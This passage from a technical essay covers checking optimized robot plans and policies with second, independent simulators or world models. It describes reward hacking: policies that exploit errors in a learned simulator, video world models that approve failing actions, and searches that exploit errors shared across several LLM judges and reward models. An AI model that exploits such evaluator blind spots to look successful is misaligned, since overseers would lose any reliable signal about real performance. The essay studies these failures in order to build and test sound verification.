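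The experiment shows that two separately built simulators can have the same blind spot. It doesn't measure how often an exploit found in one simulator also works in another, because nobody had optimized these commands against either one. Zhan and colleagues attribute the shared blind spot to a common simplification, modeling success as a fixed state rather than a process that takes time.

Researchers who test self-driving software have more experience with second simulators, but they mostly compare simulators with one another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took 400 critical scenarios from each of two commercial simulators and reran them in the other. It concludes that if a driver-assistance system's performance doesn't carry over to another simulator, expecting it to carry over to a real road is too optimistic. That is a good reason to reject a system that fails in the second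 simulator, but passing there isn't reliable evidence that the system will work on a road. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either did alone. However, these were failures in a digital twin, a simulation of a small physical car, rather than in the car itself.

In these driving tests, the optimizer looks for situations in which the simulated car fails, and the second simulator rechecks those failures to remove false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends this recheck, and *SimFusion* (2026) uses a detailed simulator to recheck every failure found in a simpler one. A situation that wrongly looks safe in the first simulator would never reach the second. The safeguard for plans has to recheck successes instead, because a planner searches for plans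 that appear to succeed.

### Training in several simulators at once

If a second simulator can expose errors in the first, a team might train the policy in both. Many robotics teams already use a method called domain randomization, in which they train a policy in thousands of versions of one simulator with slightly different masses, friction and delays. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) shows why the policy's training score is still too high.

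Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over every version that the randomization could produce, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the n versions used in training. For a policy chosen in advance, Ĵₙ(θ) is correct on average. But the optimizer returns whichever policy has the highest Ĵₙ. That maximum is at least as high as Ĵₙ(θ*), where θ* is the policy with the best true average, so

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ*).

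A policy tends to score higher in the simulator versions used to train it than in new ones. Muratore and colleagues call this difference the simulation optimization bias, and it is a form of the optimizer's curse. Suppose two policies each score 40 or 60 in any version with equal probability, independently of each other. If we choose the policy that scores higher in one version, its expected score there is 55. If we choose the one with the higher average across two versions, its expected score across them is 53.75. In a new version, the expected score is 50 in both cases.

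A model that has helped to produce a plan therefore no longer counts as held out. The bias shrinks as the number of versions grows, but the analysis assumes that the real robot falls within the same range of variations. If every version leaves out the stretching of a drive belt, adding more versions will not correct the omission.

Thanard Kurutach and colleagues applied the same idea to learned world models in 2018. They trained several neural networks on the same recordings from different starting weights, and used a randomly chosen network to predict each imagined step. This made it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one network. They also kept training the policy only while it was improving in most of the networks. This rule helps decide when to stop, but it checks the policy against the same networks that were used to train it. The networks also differ mainly in their random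 seeds, and in the image study, changing the seed reduced the overlap in errors less than any other change did.

In PolySim, Lei and colleagues trained humanoid policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together and kept MuJoCo for testing. These policies had a 52.8 percent higher success rate in MuJoCo than policies trained only in Isaac Sim, and they also ran on a real robot. This is good evidence that training in several engines removes some engine-specific exploits, though the MuJoCo result counts as evidence only because the team left that engine out of training.

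Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap to reality than any single one. The proof assumes that some mixture has a smaller worst-case error across situations, measured against the real dynamics, than the best simulator. Whether that is true depends on how much error the simulators share. Suppose one simulator misplaces a foot by 4 centimetres on ice and is exact on sand, while another does the reverse. Choosing between their predictions at random gives an average error of 2 centimetres on each surface, which halves the worst case. If both are 4 centimetres off on ice, every mixture is too.

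A team can also lose its held-out simulator by unintentionally using it for training. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) describes the training of Apollo, a large humanoid robot. A policy first learned to walk in a simplified Isaac Lab model with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. The team then trained a new policy to imitate the first one's movements in a detailed MuJoCo model, and put the new policy on the robot. The team calls the MuJoCo model a "validation simulation" and had used careful measurements to make it match the hardware well. But because they trained the final policy in it, a good score there is no longer an independent check.

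A third simulator would restore the check, but it might be too expensive. Morgenstein and colleagues say that teams with one mature validation simulator often can't meet the engineering cost of supporting another.

### A learned simulator that almost never predicted a fall

The clearest case of a second simulator catching faults in optimized policies comes from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026). The paper examines the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The model's developers had released the code, one trained model and a recording of ten 20-second walks made in a physics simulator.

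Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new versions on eight of the ten walks, about 0.1 percent as much data as the developers reported using. He also built a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo. The developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so the MuJoCo model was reasonable for testing other policies.

In a pilot study, Singh trained policies inside the released model and three of the rebuilt models, then ran the policies in MuJoCo. The imagined return is the total reward that a model predicted for the policy trained in it.

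| Simulator used for training | Imagined return | Episodes with a fall in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt model 1 | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt model 2 | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt model 3 | 3.79 | 100% |

The policies with the higher predicted returns were the ones that always fell. Part of the difference in returns may come from the reward, because the released model includes a penalty for uncertain predictions and the three rebuilt models had none. The finding that these policies always fell doesn't depend on comparing returns.

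Most of the result is explained by the recording, which contains no falls in its 10,000 time steps, so the rebuilt models had no example to learn from. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of imagined episodes, while the same policies fell every time in MuJoCo. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt models the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within the last 0.2 seconds in no more than 12 percent of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

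A policy trained in one of the three rebuilt models would probably have appeared to work in the other two, because all three shared a recording and a design and rarely predicted a fall. Singh did not test this by running a policy from one rebuilt model inside another. There is some reason for doubt, because when Singh rebuilt the network with five output heads and trained it on the same walks, it predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about the 17th step. A model trained without any examples of falls can therefore also predict too many.

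MuJoCo needs no recordings of falls, because it computes falls from gravity and contact. When Singh replayed the recorded commands in his version, its predictions after two seconds were worse than a forecast that the robot's state would not change, but it still separated the developers' good policy from the three bad ones. A checking model can be useful without predicting every movement correctly, as long as it doesn't share the error that the plan exploits. The evidence is limited to one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nobody ran the three failing policies on a real ANYmal.

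### Penalties for disagreement

Developers can also use several models to keep a policy away from situations that the models predict poorly. In 2020, researchers introduced methods such as MOPO, which subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the predicted reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The version of the Robotic World Model that learns only from recordings has five output heads, which all predict the next state. It uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

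Singh found that this spread ranked errors very well. After 100 imagined steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But the spread was far too small. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68 percent expected if the spread had been the right size. These figures may overstate the model's performance, because the released model may have trained on the walks Singh used to test it.

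A larger λ can't fully correct this, because the shortfall grows over time. To cover 68 percent of outcomes, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step, 31 times after 100 steps and 42 times after 368.

The five heads share 89 percent of the parameters behind any one prediction. The released code also averages the five predictions after every step and feeds the average back to every head, which keeps their predictions from diverging. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. Training five separate networks also helped, but their predictions were still much too confident.

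The ranking is useful during a search because it steers the policy away from the worst-predicted situations, but it is a poor basis for a final verdict, which depends on the size of the error. The spread also can't reveal an error that all five heads make, because a shared error doesn't change the differences between their predictions.

The penalty can also be too strong. In a model that Singh trained from scratch on six million steps of MuJoCo data, the heads disagreed more than in the released model. The policy learned to end each imagined episode almost immediately because the penalty for continuing was greater than any reward for walking.

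### Better predictions and worse walking

In Singh's test, accuracy on recorded motion was not a reliable basis for choosing a simulator. Singh made small changes to copies of the released model by training them briefly on data from the MuJoCo robot, then trained new policies inside 18 of the copies. All 18 predicted held-out MuJoCo motion more accurately than the released model, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies from 13 of them failed to walk.

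Only two of the 18 copies were more accurate 100 steps ahead, so a longer test would have revealed some of the damage. But the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking was 0.16, with a 95 percent interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether one predicts the other. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed.

A check with a trusted policy worked better. Singh ran the developers' walking policy inside each copy and recorded how well it followed commands and how much the five heads disagreed. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. One simulator built from scratch was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the trusted policy fell in 39 percent of the episodes simulated in it and in none of those simulated in the released model. Singh cautions that the test may only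 measure how far a copy has moved from the original. The test also requires a policy that already works.

One likely explanation is that the accuracy tests use recorded commands, while policies in training reach situations the recordings don't cover. Singh used these simulators as planning models and did not test how well they work for evaluating policies trained elsewhere.

### Video world models that expect success

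Robotics teams have begun to replace physics simulators with video world models, networks that generate the camera images a robot would see after a series of actions. A person or another program judges from the images whether the robot succeeded. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that success rates in one such model, WorldGym, correlated at 0.78 with success rates on real tabletop tasks. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 for a model trained on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations, but the comparison is with LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, and not with real robots.

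As with the protein predictors, a model that ranks candidates well can still be unreliable for approving a single one. Suppose three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time on the robot, and a video model predicts 70, 80 and 90 percent. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real rates, but the model overrates the worst policy by 50 percentage points. Developers can estimate and correct such a bias by running some trials both in the model and on the robot. According to the survey, this gives a valid range for real performance with 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials than testing on hardware alone would need.

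Several video models overrate failing actions. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper open too early, and then ran the altered actions to see which ones failed. For tasks in LIBERO, they used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts both future images and a value between 0 and 1 for the chance of success. In the next table, a value above 0.5 counts as approval. "Repaired" refers to a version of the model that they trained further on altered actions from the Goal tasks.

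| LIBERO tasks | Released: failures approved | Released: successes approved | Repaired: failures approved | Repaired: successes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Spatial | 66% | 63% | 48% | 65% |
| Object | 55% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The released model approved failing actions slightly more often than successful ones on the Goal tasks, but rejected nearly everything on LIBERO-10. World models are therefore not always optimistic, and one with few false acceptances may still fail to distinguish success from failure.

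Xu and colleagues give an explanation similar to the missing falls. If the training data show only one action in each situation, a model can fit them without learning what a different action would have done. They therefore add both failed and successful variations from the same starting point. In a matched test, adding these variations helped the model distinguish success from failure much better than adding the same number of ordinary failed attempts. On a real robot arm, a model trained further only on successful demonstrations predicted success-like images for 27 of 30 failing action sequences. The model trained with the added variations did so for 10.

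Ctrl-World, the second family of models they studied, had the same tendency. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the two families overrate the same failures, but even independent errors would not help much, because two models that each approved 79 percent of failing actions would both approve 62 percent. The failing actions were also simple alterations that nobody had optimized. PrimeSim's developers already train policies inside their model, and an optimizer could find the failures the model overrates most.

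## Measuring how much error two world models share

The 62 percent rate at which two video world models would both approve failing actions assumes that their errors are independent. If they shared all their errors, the rate would be 79 percent. Finding out where a real pair falls requires running the same plans in both models and comparing their forecasts with known outcomes.

### Counting joint failures

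Suppose a team does this with 1,000 ordinary plans and counts a failure whenever a model overrates a plan by more than a set margin. Each model fails on 100 plans.

| | Checking model fails | Checking model doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning model fails** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Planning model doesn't fail** | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the two models failed independently, both would fail on about 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 plans. Both actually failed on 40, four times as many. The top row matters most for the safeguard because it shows that the checking model fails on 40 percent of the plans where the planning model fails, compared with only 10 percent of all plans.

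The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, with a one for each failure. If P_A and P_B are the two failure rates and P_both is the rate of joint failure, then

φ = (P_both − P_A P_B) / √(P_A(1 − P_A) P_B(1 − P_B)) = (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.33.

Chance-corrected agreement, κ, gives the same result here. Both models fail or neither does on 88 percent of the plans, compared with 82 percent expected by chance, so κ = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that this kind of κ is a rescaled covariance. It therefore measures the same excess of joint failures as the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

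*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as a rate of copying. If two models fail equally often, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, while producing the rest independently, to reach the observed agreement. With a failure rate of 10 percent, a checking model that copied a third of its results would repeat 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 40 percent of the planning model's failures, as in the table.

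This interpretation doesn't hold when the two models fail at different rates. Suppose a better checking model fails on only 20 plans, all of which the planning model also fails on. κ barely changes, to 0.31, but the checking model now repeats only 20 percent of the planning model's failures instead of 40 percent.

κ is also a noisy measure. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95 percent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test inputs, and they found that many published differences between image models were too small to be statistically significant. They recommend drawing the inputs again at random with replacement, recalculating κ many times and reporting the range.

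Plain κ also counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ, a flaw that Goel and colleagues corrected in their version. For world models, counting only overestimates as failures reduces this problem, because when both models fail, both have rated the plan too highly.

### Correlating the sizes of the errors

The carry-over formula requires ρ, the correlation between the sizes of the errors. φ is a poor substitute because reducing each error to a yes or no discards information and usually lowers the correlation. If the errors behind the table are jointly normal, ρ has to be about 0.61 to produce 40 joint failures. Statisticians call this estimate the tetrachoric correlation.

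The difference is large enough to mislead a developer. In the earlier example with 10,000 equally bad plans and the planning error held at its average, the false acceptance rate is 3 percent when ρ is 0.33 and 21 percent when ρ is 0.61.

If the team has recorded the scores, it can correlate the errors directly. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) did this for forecasts of how much work software projects would take. The errors of different statistical models correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.97. One data set also included a person's first estimate, whose errors correlated with the models' errors at only 0.31 to 0.34. According to the paper, a low correlation doesn't prove that the person used independent information.

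The result also depends on which plans the team pools. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a language model that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Picking answers by the model's scores achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones.

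Pooling different tasks can also inflate the correlation between two models' errors. Suppose two models both overrate every plan for an icy road by 20 points, but their errors are otherwise unrelated. Their errors will still be correlated across a mix of icy and dry roads. The extra 20 points don't affect which icy plan the optimizer picks, so the carry-over formula needs the correlation among plans for the same task. But they help a bad icy plan reach a fixed threshold, so the team should also report each model's average error for each task.

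Fortuna and Bertalanič had a similar problem with prompts. Errors from copies of one model had correlations of up to 0.65 because different runs used different versions of the prompt. When they subtracted each run's average error from the errors in that run, the correlations fell almost to zero.

Another mistake is to correlate the models' verdicts instead of their errors. Suppose half the plans are good, and two models independently accept 90 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the bad ones. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64 because both models are usually right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items. For world models, the equivalent is to calculate it separately for good and bad plans.

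### The effective number of models

A team with more than two models can summarize their error correlations as an effective number of models, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of models and ρ is their average error correlation. Five models at ρ = 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives an upper limit of 1/ρ, or 1.25 here, however many models there are. If the errors differ in size, the effective number is the average variance of the individual models' errors divided by the variance of their averaged error.

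Other definitions can give very different results. A common alternative, based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, equals J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ²) when every correlation is ρ (*Designing Independent Variation*, 2026). For ten models at ρ = 0.3, the first formula gives 2.7 and the alternative gives 5.5.

Some published estimates of the effective number of independent models also treat correct agreement as dependence. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models classified software packages. The variance of the vote count was 3.1 times what independent votes would produce, so the paper concludes that the five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. But this calculation uses the models' answers, not their errors, so it would count five perfect models as one because they would always agree.

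Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied the errors of nine language models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were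 independent.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Unanimous answers from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time, so the models' agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

Item difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli grouped the items by how much the people had disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. This preserved how often each model failed at each level of difficulty but broke any other link between the models, and the average φ fell to 0.06. Even when Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the seven that remained were equivalent to only 1.9 independent models.

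Some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number rose to 2.7. But it was 2.0 on a separate test where the task was to pick the better of two responses and the correct answers were fixed.

A single effective number can also fail to reflect an improvement. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven language-model judges with a separate verification signal. The panel became more accurate overall, and by more than ten percentage points on items that had divided the judges four to three, but the effective number showed no clear change. One vote can change the result only on these close items, while the effective number averages over all items. For world models, it would also average over many plans that no optimizer would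 choose.

### When every model fails

With one planning model and one checking model, the two failure rates and φ determine how often both fail. If a team adds a second checking model, the failure rates and the φ for each pair are no longer enough to determine how often all three fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with two hypothetical groups of three models.

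| Models that fail on a plan | Share of plans, group 1 | Share of plans, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

In both groups, each model fails on half the plans and each pair fails together on a quarter, so φ is zero for every pair. Comparing only pairs would therefore miss that the models in each group are not independent. The models in group 1 never all fail together, while those in group 2 all fail together on a quarter of the plans, twice as often as independent models would.

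This matters for a veto, because a bad plan goes ahead only if every model approves it. Suppose all models approve the same 1 percent of bad plans, and each independently approves 5 percent of the rest. The chance that J models all approve a bad plan is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ᴶ.

This is 6 percent for one model, 1.25 percent for two and 1.01 percent for three. Adding more models can never lower it below 1 percent.

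Chen looked for such a floor in the answers of 67 language models to 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 percent. A calculation that used the correlation between every pair of models and assumed normally distributed underlying errors predicted 2.3 percent. A simpler version of the calculation matched the observed rate for random pairs of models, but the gap between the predicted and observed rates grew as Chen added models.

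Seventeen is a small count, so the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A few wrong answer keys could also have contributed to the count. Such errors are less likely in Chen's programming test, where all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems, because Chen kept only problems with a reference solution that passed the tests.

Chen also mistakenly used φ, which averaged 0.53, instead of the underlying tetrachoric correlation, which was 0.78, in an earlier version of the analysis. This made the observed rate of total failure look 32 times higher than predicted, rather than about 2.5 times.

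The question format also affected the result. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of the questions. Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test can hide questions that every model would otherwise get wrong. A world model that only has to predict success or failure can also be right by luck, so its detailed forecast is worth checking against the outcome too.

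### What the models' outputs cannot reveal

All these measures require known outcomes, which are expensive to obtain because the plans have to be run. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the models' own scores are not enough. They study an optimizer that draws K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score from J models. Those are reward models that score written answers, but the algebra applies to any scores.

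For a given task, they write model j's score as

score = true value + task offset + error.

An error that all the models share cancels out of their disagreement, as in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. The proof also shows that no calculation from the scores alone can detect such an error. Suppose the optimizer has two candidate plans, and both models give plan A 80 points and plan B 60. These scores may equal the true values, or the true values may be 50 and 90, with both models overrating A by 30 points and underrating B by 30. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two. In general, adding any amount to a plan's true value and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

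Adding more plans or models doesn't solve this. The team needs either outside evidence about the outcomes or an assumption about the structure of the shared error, and it can't verify that assumption from the scores alone.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much error a search can exploit. Let v be the variance of the models' average error. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with this variance, the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate is at most

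task offset + √(2v ln K).

This holds because the chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. On average, the chosen candidate's true value is below that of the best available candidate by at most twice the square-root term. The offset cancels because it is the same for every candidate.

| Models averaged | v | Limit for K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 4.3 |
| Five, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 3.9 |
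| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The table assumes no offset and a variance of 1 for each model's error. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the limit by 22 percent. But measuring v doesn't show that the tails are light enough for this limit to hold, and heavier tails could make the real overestimate much larger.

In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Picking answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 10 percent of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than picking by a single model's score. The average also overrated the chosen answers less. None of five other rules for choosing among or combining the scores clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average. In a separate test, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only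 about 1.5 independent ones, but that figure may be too low because their errors were measured against another reward model.

### Errors in the reference

A team that can't observe true outcomes has to use a reference, such as a more detailed simulator, a sensor or a human judge. If the reference is wrong by η, each model's measured error is its real error minus η. Because η is the same for every model, it looks exactly like shared error.

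Suppose two models and the reference each have errors with a variance of 1, and all three errors are uncorrelated. Each model's measured error then has a variance of 2. The two measured errors have a covariance of 1 because both include the reference's error, so the measured correlation ρ is 0.5 even though the true one is zero.

A second reference can correct this. The team measures one model's error, a, against the first reference, and the other model's error, b, against the second. The product of the two measured errors is

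(a − η₁)(b − η₂) = ab − aη₂ − bη₁ + η₁η₂.

If the references' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, the last three terms average zero, leaving the true covariance. Measuring one model's error against both references gives the true variance of that error, and ρ can then be calculated from the covariance and the two models' variances. Afrin and Shihab tested the method in a simulation where the true variance of an averaged error was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one noisy reference and 0.623 with two.

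Suitable references are hard to find. In one comparison, the references were two reward models from different families. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. A better pair would work by different means, such as a camera and a scale under the table for a robot that lifts boxes.

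A reference can also make shared error look too small. Suppose the reference is a detailed simulator that leaves out gusts between buildings, and two drone models leave out the same gusts. Subtracting the simulator's score from theirs cancels the error from the gusts, so the models look more independent than they are. Checking against a second simulator with the same omission wouldn't reveal the shared error.

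Afrin and Shihab combined the two-reference method with their search limit to produce a certificate, which is a guaranteed upper limit on the chosen candidate's error, apart from the task offset. It starts with m pairs of candidates, each pair for the same task, and estimates v from the differences within pairs, so any task offset cancels. It then adds a safety margin for the limited sample, which in their test was

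4 × √(ln(1/0.025) / (2m)).

With 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, about 36 times the median estimate of v, which was 0.017. In all 855 combinations of models, scoring rules and search strengths, the certified bound on the error was no tighter than the limit already set by the scoring scale. Reducing the margin to the size of the median estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

The certificate needs so many trials because it assumes only that the scores are bounded. A team that just wants to know how often the checking model approves bad plans can count approvals instead, which takes far fewer trials.

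### A test for two world models

The false acceptance rate on optimized plans can be measured directly, without estimating ρ:

1. The team freezes both models and sets the standard for acceptance. The optimizer has no access to the checking model.
2. It optimizes plans against the planning model for many separate tasks, at several search strengths, for example by comparing 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates.
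3. At each strength, it picks plans at random from those that are safe to try, without looking at the checking model's verdicts. It runs them in reality or, if that is impossible, in a trusted reference.
4. It keeps the plans that fail and records how many of them the checking model approves. The plans that succeed show how many good plans the checking model would reject.
5. It reports the false acceptance rate separately for each search strength.

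Measuring the false acceptance rate at several search strengths also helps to detect shared error. In the earlier example, the rate rose with search strength only when ρ was positive, so a clear rise is a warning even if all the rates are still low.

The same runs give a direct estimate of the carry-over fraction. If the planning model overrates the tested plans by 40 points on average and the checking model overrates them by 10, a quarter of the error has carried over. Random noise in the reference doesn't bias these averages if it averages zero, although it does bias a correlation. The estimate uses all the tested plans, including the ones that succeed.

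### How many failures to examine

Suppose the checking model rejects every failed plan in the test. If its true false acceptance rate were p, it would reject all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bound the rate at 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 percent when p is 0.01:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

The team therefore needs 299 failures, or about 300. A bound of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. Any approvals raise the number.

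| Failed plans approved | Failures needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The team should fix the number of failures before testing, because extending the test after each approval until a bound holds would lower the confidence in that bound. The table counts failures, so the number of runs depends on how often plans fail. Collecting 300 failures takes about 600 runs if half the optimized plans fail and about 6,000 if one in 20 fails. Each search strength needs its own 300 failures. For 95 percent confidence that the bounds at four strengths all hold, the team needs about 436 failures at each.

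A much smaller test is enough to expose a bad checking model. The earlier example, with ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 candidates, had a false acceptance rate of 11 percent. A checking model with that rate has a 97 percent chance of accepting at least one of 30 failures.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but plans from one search are often near copies. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the standard correction for repeated trials. If each of n tasks has m trials, and results within a task have correlation r, the nm trials carry about as much information as nm / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten failures from each of 30 searches count as about 55 independent failures, which supports a bound of only about 5 percent. Taking one plan from each search avoids the problem.

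Mistakes in the reference can also distort the count. If six of the 300 plans it records as failures are actually good, a checking model that correctly approves all six will seem to have a false acceptance rate of 2 percent. The team should use another method to recheck every apparent false acceptance and some of the rejections, because rechecking the acceptances alone can only lower the measured rate.

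Leaving out every plan that might break the robot is a more serious problem, because the bound then doesn't cover those plans, which may exploit the largest errors. A padded floor, a cheaper robot or lower speeds would let the team include some of them, but a plan that fails at full speed may succeed at half speed.

### Why a stronger search voids the bound

The bound applies only to failures like those in the sample, and a stronger search produces different ones. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8 percent for a search among 10 candidates to 11 percent for a search among 10,000. A large enough test of the 10-candidate search would correctly put its rate below 1 percent. Examining more of its failures would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the higher rate of the larger search.

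A smooth trend across the tested optimization strengths may not continue at stronger ones, because the optimizer may reach a kind of situation that never appeared in the test and that both models overrate. Large errors can also coincide more often than ρ suggests. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that learn from earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred and light-tailed whatever the search has already found. They warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving a policy into situations where the models' calibration fails.

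A team needs a new sample of failures if it changes its optimizer or runs the old one longer than in the test, because the number of candidates doesn't fully measure search strength. It also needs a new sample if it uses the approved failures to repair the checking model, because the repaired model has already been adjusted to those failures.

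## Building a checking model whose errors differ

If a checking model approves too many bad plans, the team has to change it, but making it more accurate may not be enough. More accurate drone models, for example, still left out the gusts between buildings. The team needs a checking model that is wrong about different plans than the planning model is, or one whose errors never make a plan look better than it is.

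### Requiring a different method

Separate teams may choose the same methods, so a project can require them to use different ones, which is called forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989) gave the covariance formula that shows when this helps.

In that formula, E[θ_A θ_B] is the probability that models built with methods A and B both fail, which here means approving a bad plan. For two models built with method A, it is E[θ_A²]. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

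E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

A mixed pair therefore does at least as well as the average of the two same-method pairs. A team that can't tell which of two methods is better should use one of each.

A mixed pair can still approve more bad plans than two models built with the better method. Suppose models built with either method tend to approve the same bad plans, but a model built with method B is three times as likely to approve each one. A mixed pair then approves bad plans three times as often as two models built with method A, and a third as often as two built with method B.

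For the safeguard, the averages are taken over the bad plans an optimizer returns, so the checking model should be strong where the planning model is weak. If the planning model learned from recordings, its weak points include whatever the recordings lack. A checking model built from physical laws can fill some of these gaps. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a) metres. With the right value of a, this formula gives both the 200 metres of the earlier icy-road example and the 25 metres of a warm day. It needs no recordings of icy roads, but it needs a value for a. If the model's builders measure a on warm days and use that value everywhere, their model will also predict 25 metres on ice.

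The second method also has to be reasonably accurate. In the earlier example with 10,000 equally bad plans, a threshold of 3 and an average planning error of 3.85, a checking model as accurate as the planning model has a false acceptance rate of 19 percent at ρ = 0.6. An equally accurate physical model with ρ = 0.2 reduces this to 1 percent. But if the physical model's errors are spread twice as widely, the rate is 23 percent, higher than with the more correlated model.

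Each kind of forced difference leaves some shared errors in place.

| What the second team changes | Errors this can remove | Errors that survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps in the first team's recordings | Situations neither team recorded | New trials, including failures |
| Method | Errors in how one kind of model extrapolates | Wrong constants taken from the same measurements | Often lower accuracy on ordinary plans |
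| Assumptions and parameters | Wrong numbers in a shared file | Effects that both teams leave out | Repeating measurements |
| Definition of success | One team's misreading of the goal | Mistakes in the goal itself | Disputes over which reading is right |

### How much forcing has helped in experiments

Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, tested forced diversity on programs that control a runway cable for stopping aircraft. He produced the programs by genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly tests a population of programs, keeps the better ones and recombines their parts. He created 29 methods by varying seven design decisions, such as which test cases to use during development and whether a program could contain a subroutine, and produced 15 programs with each method.

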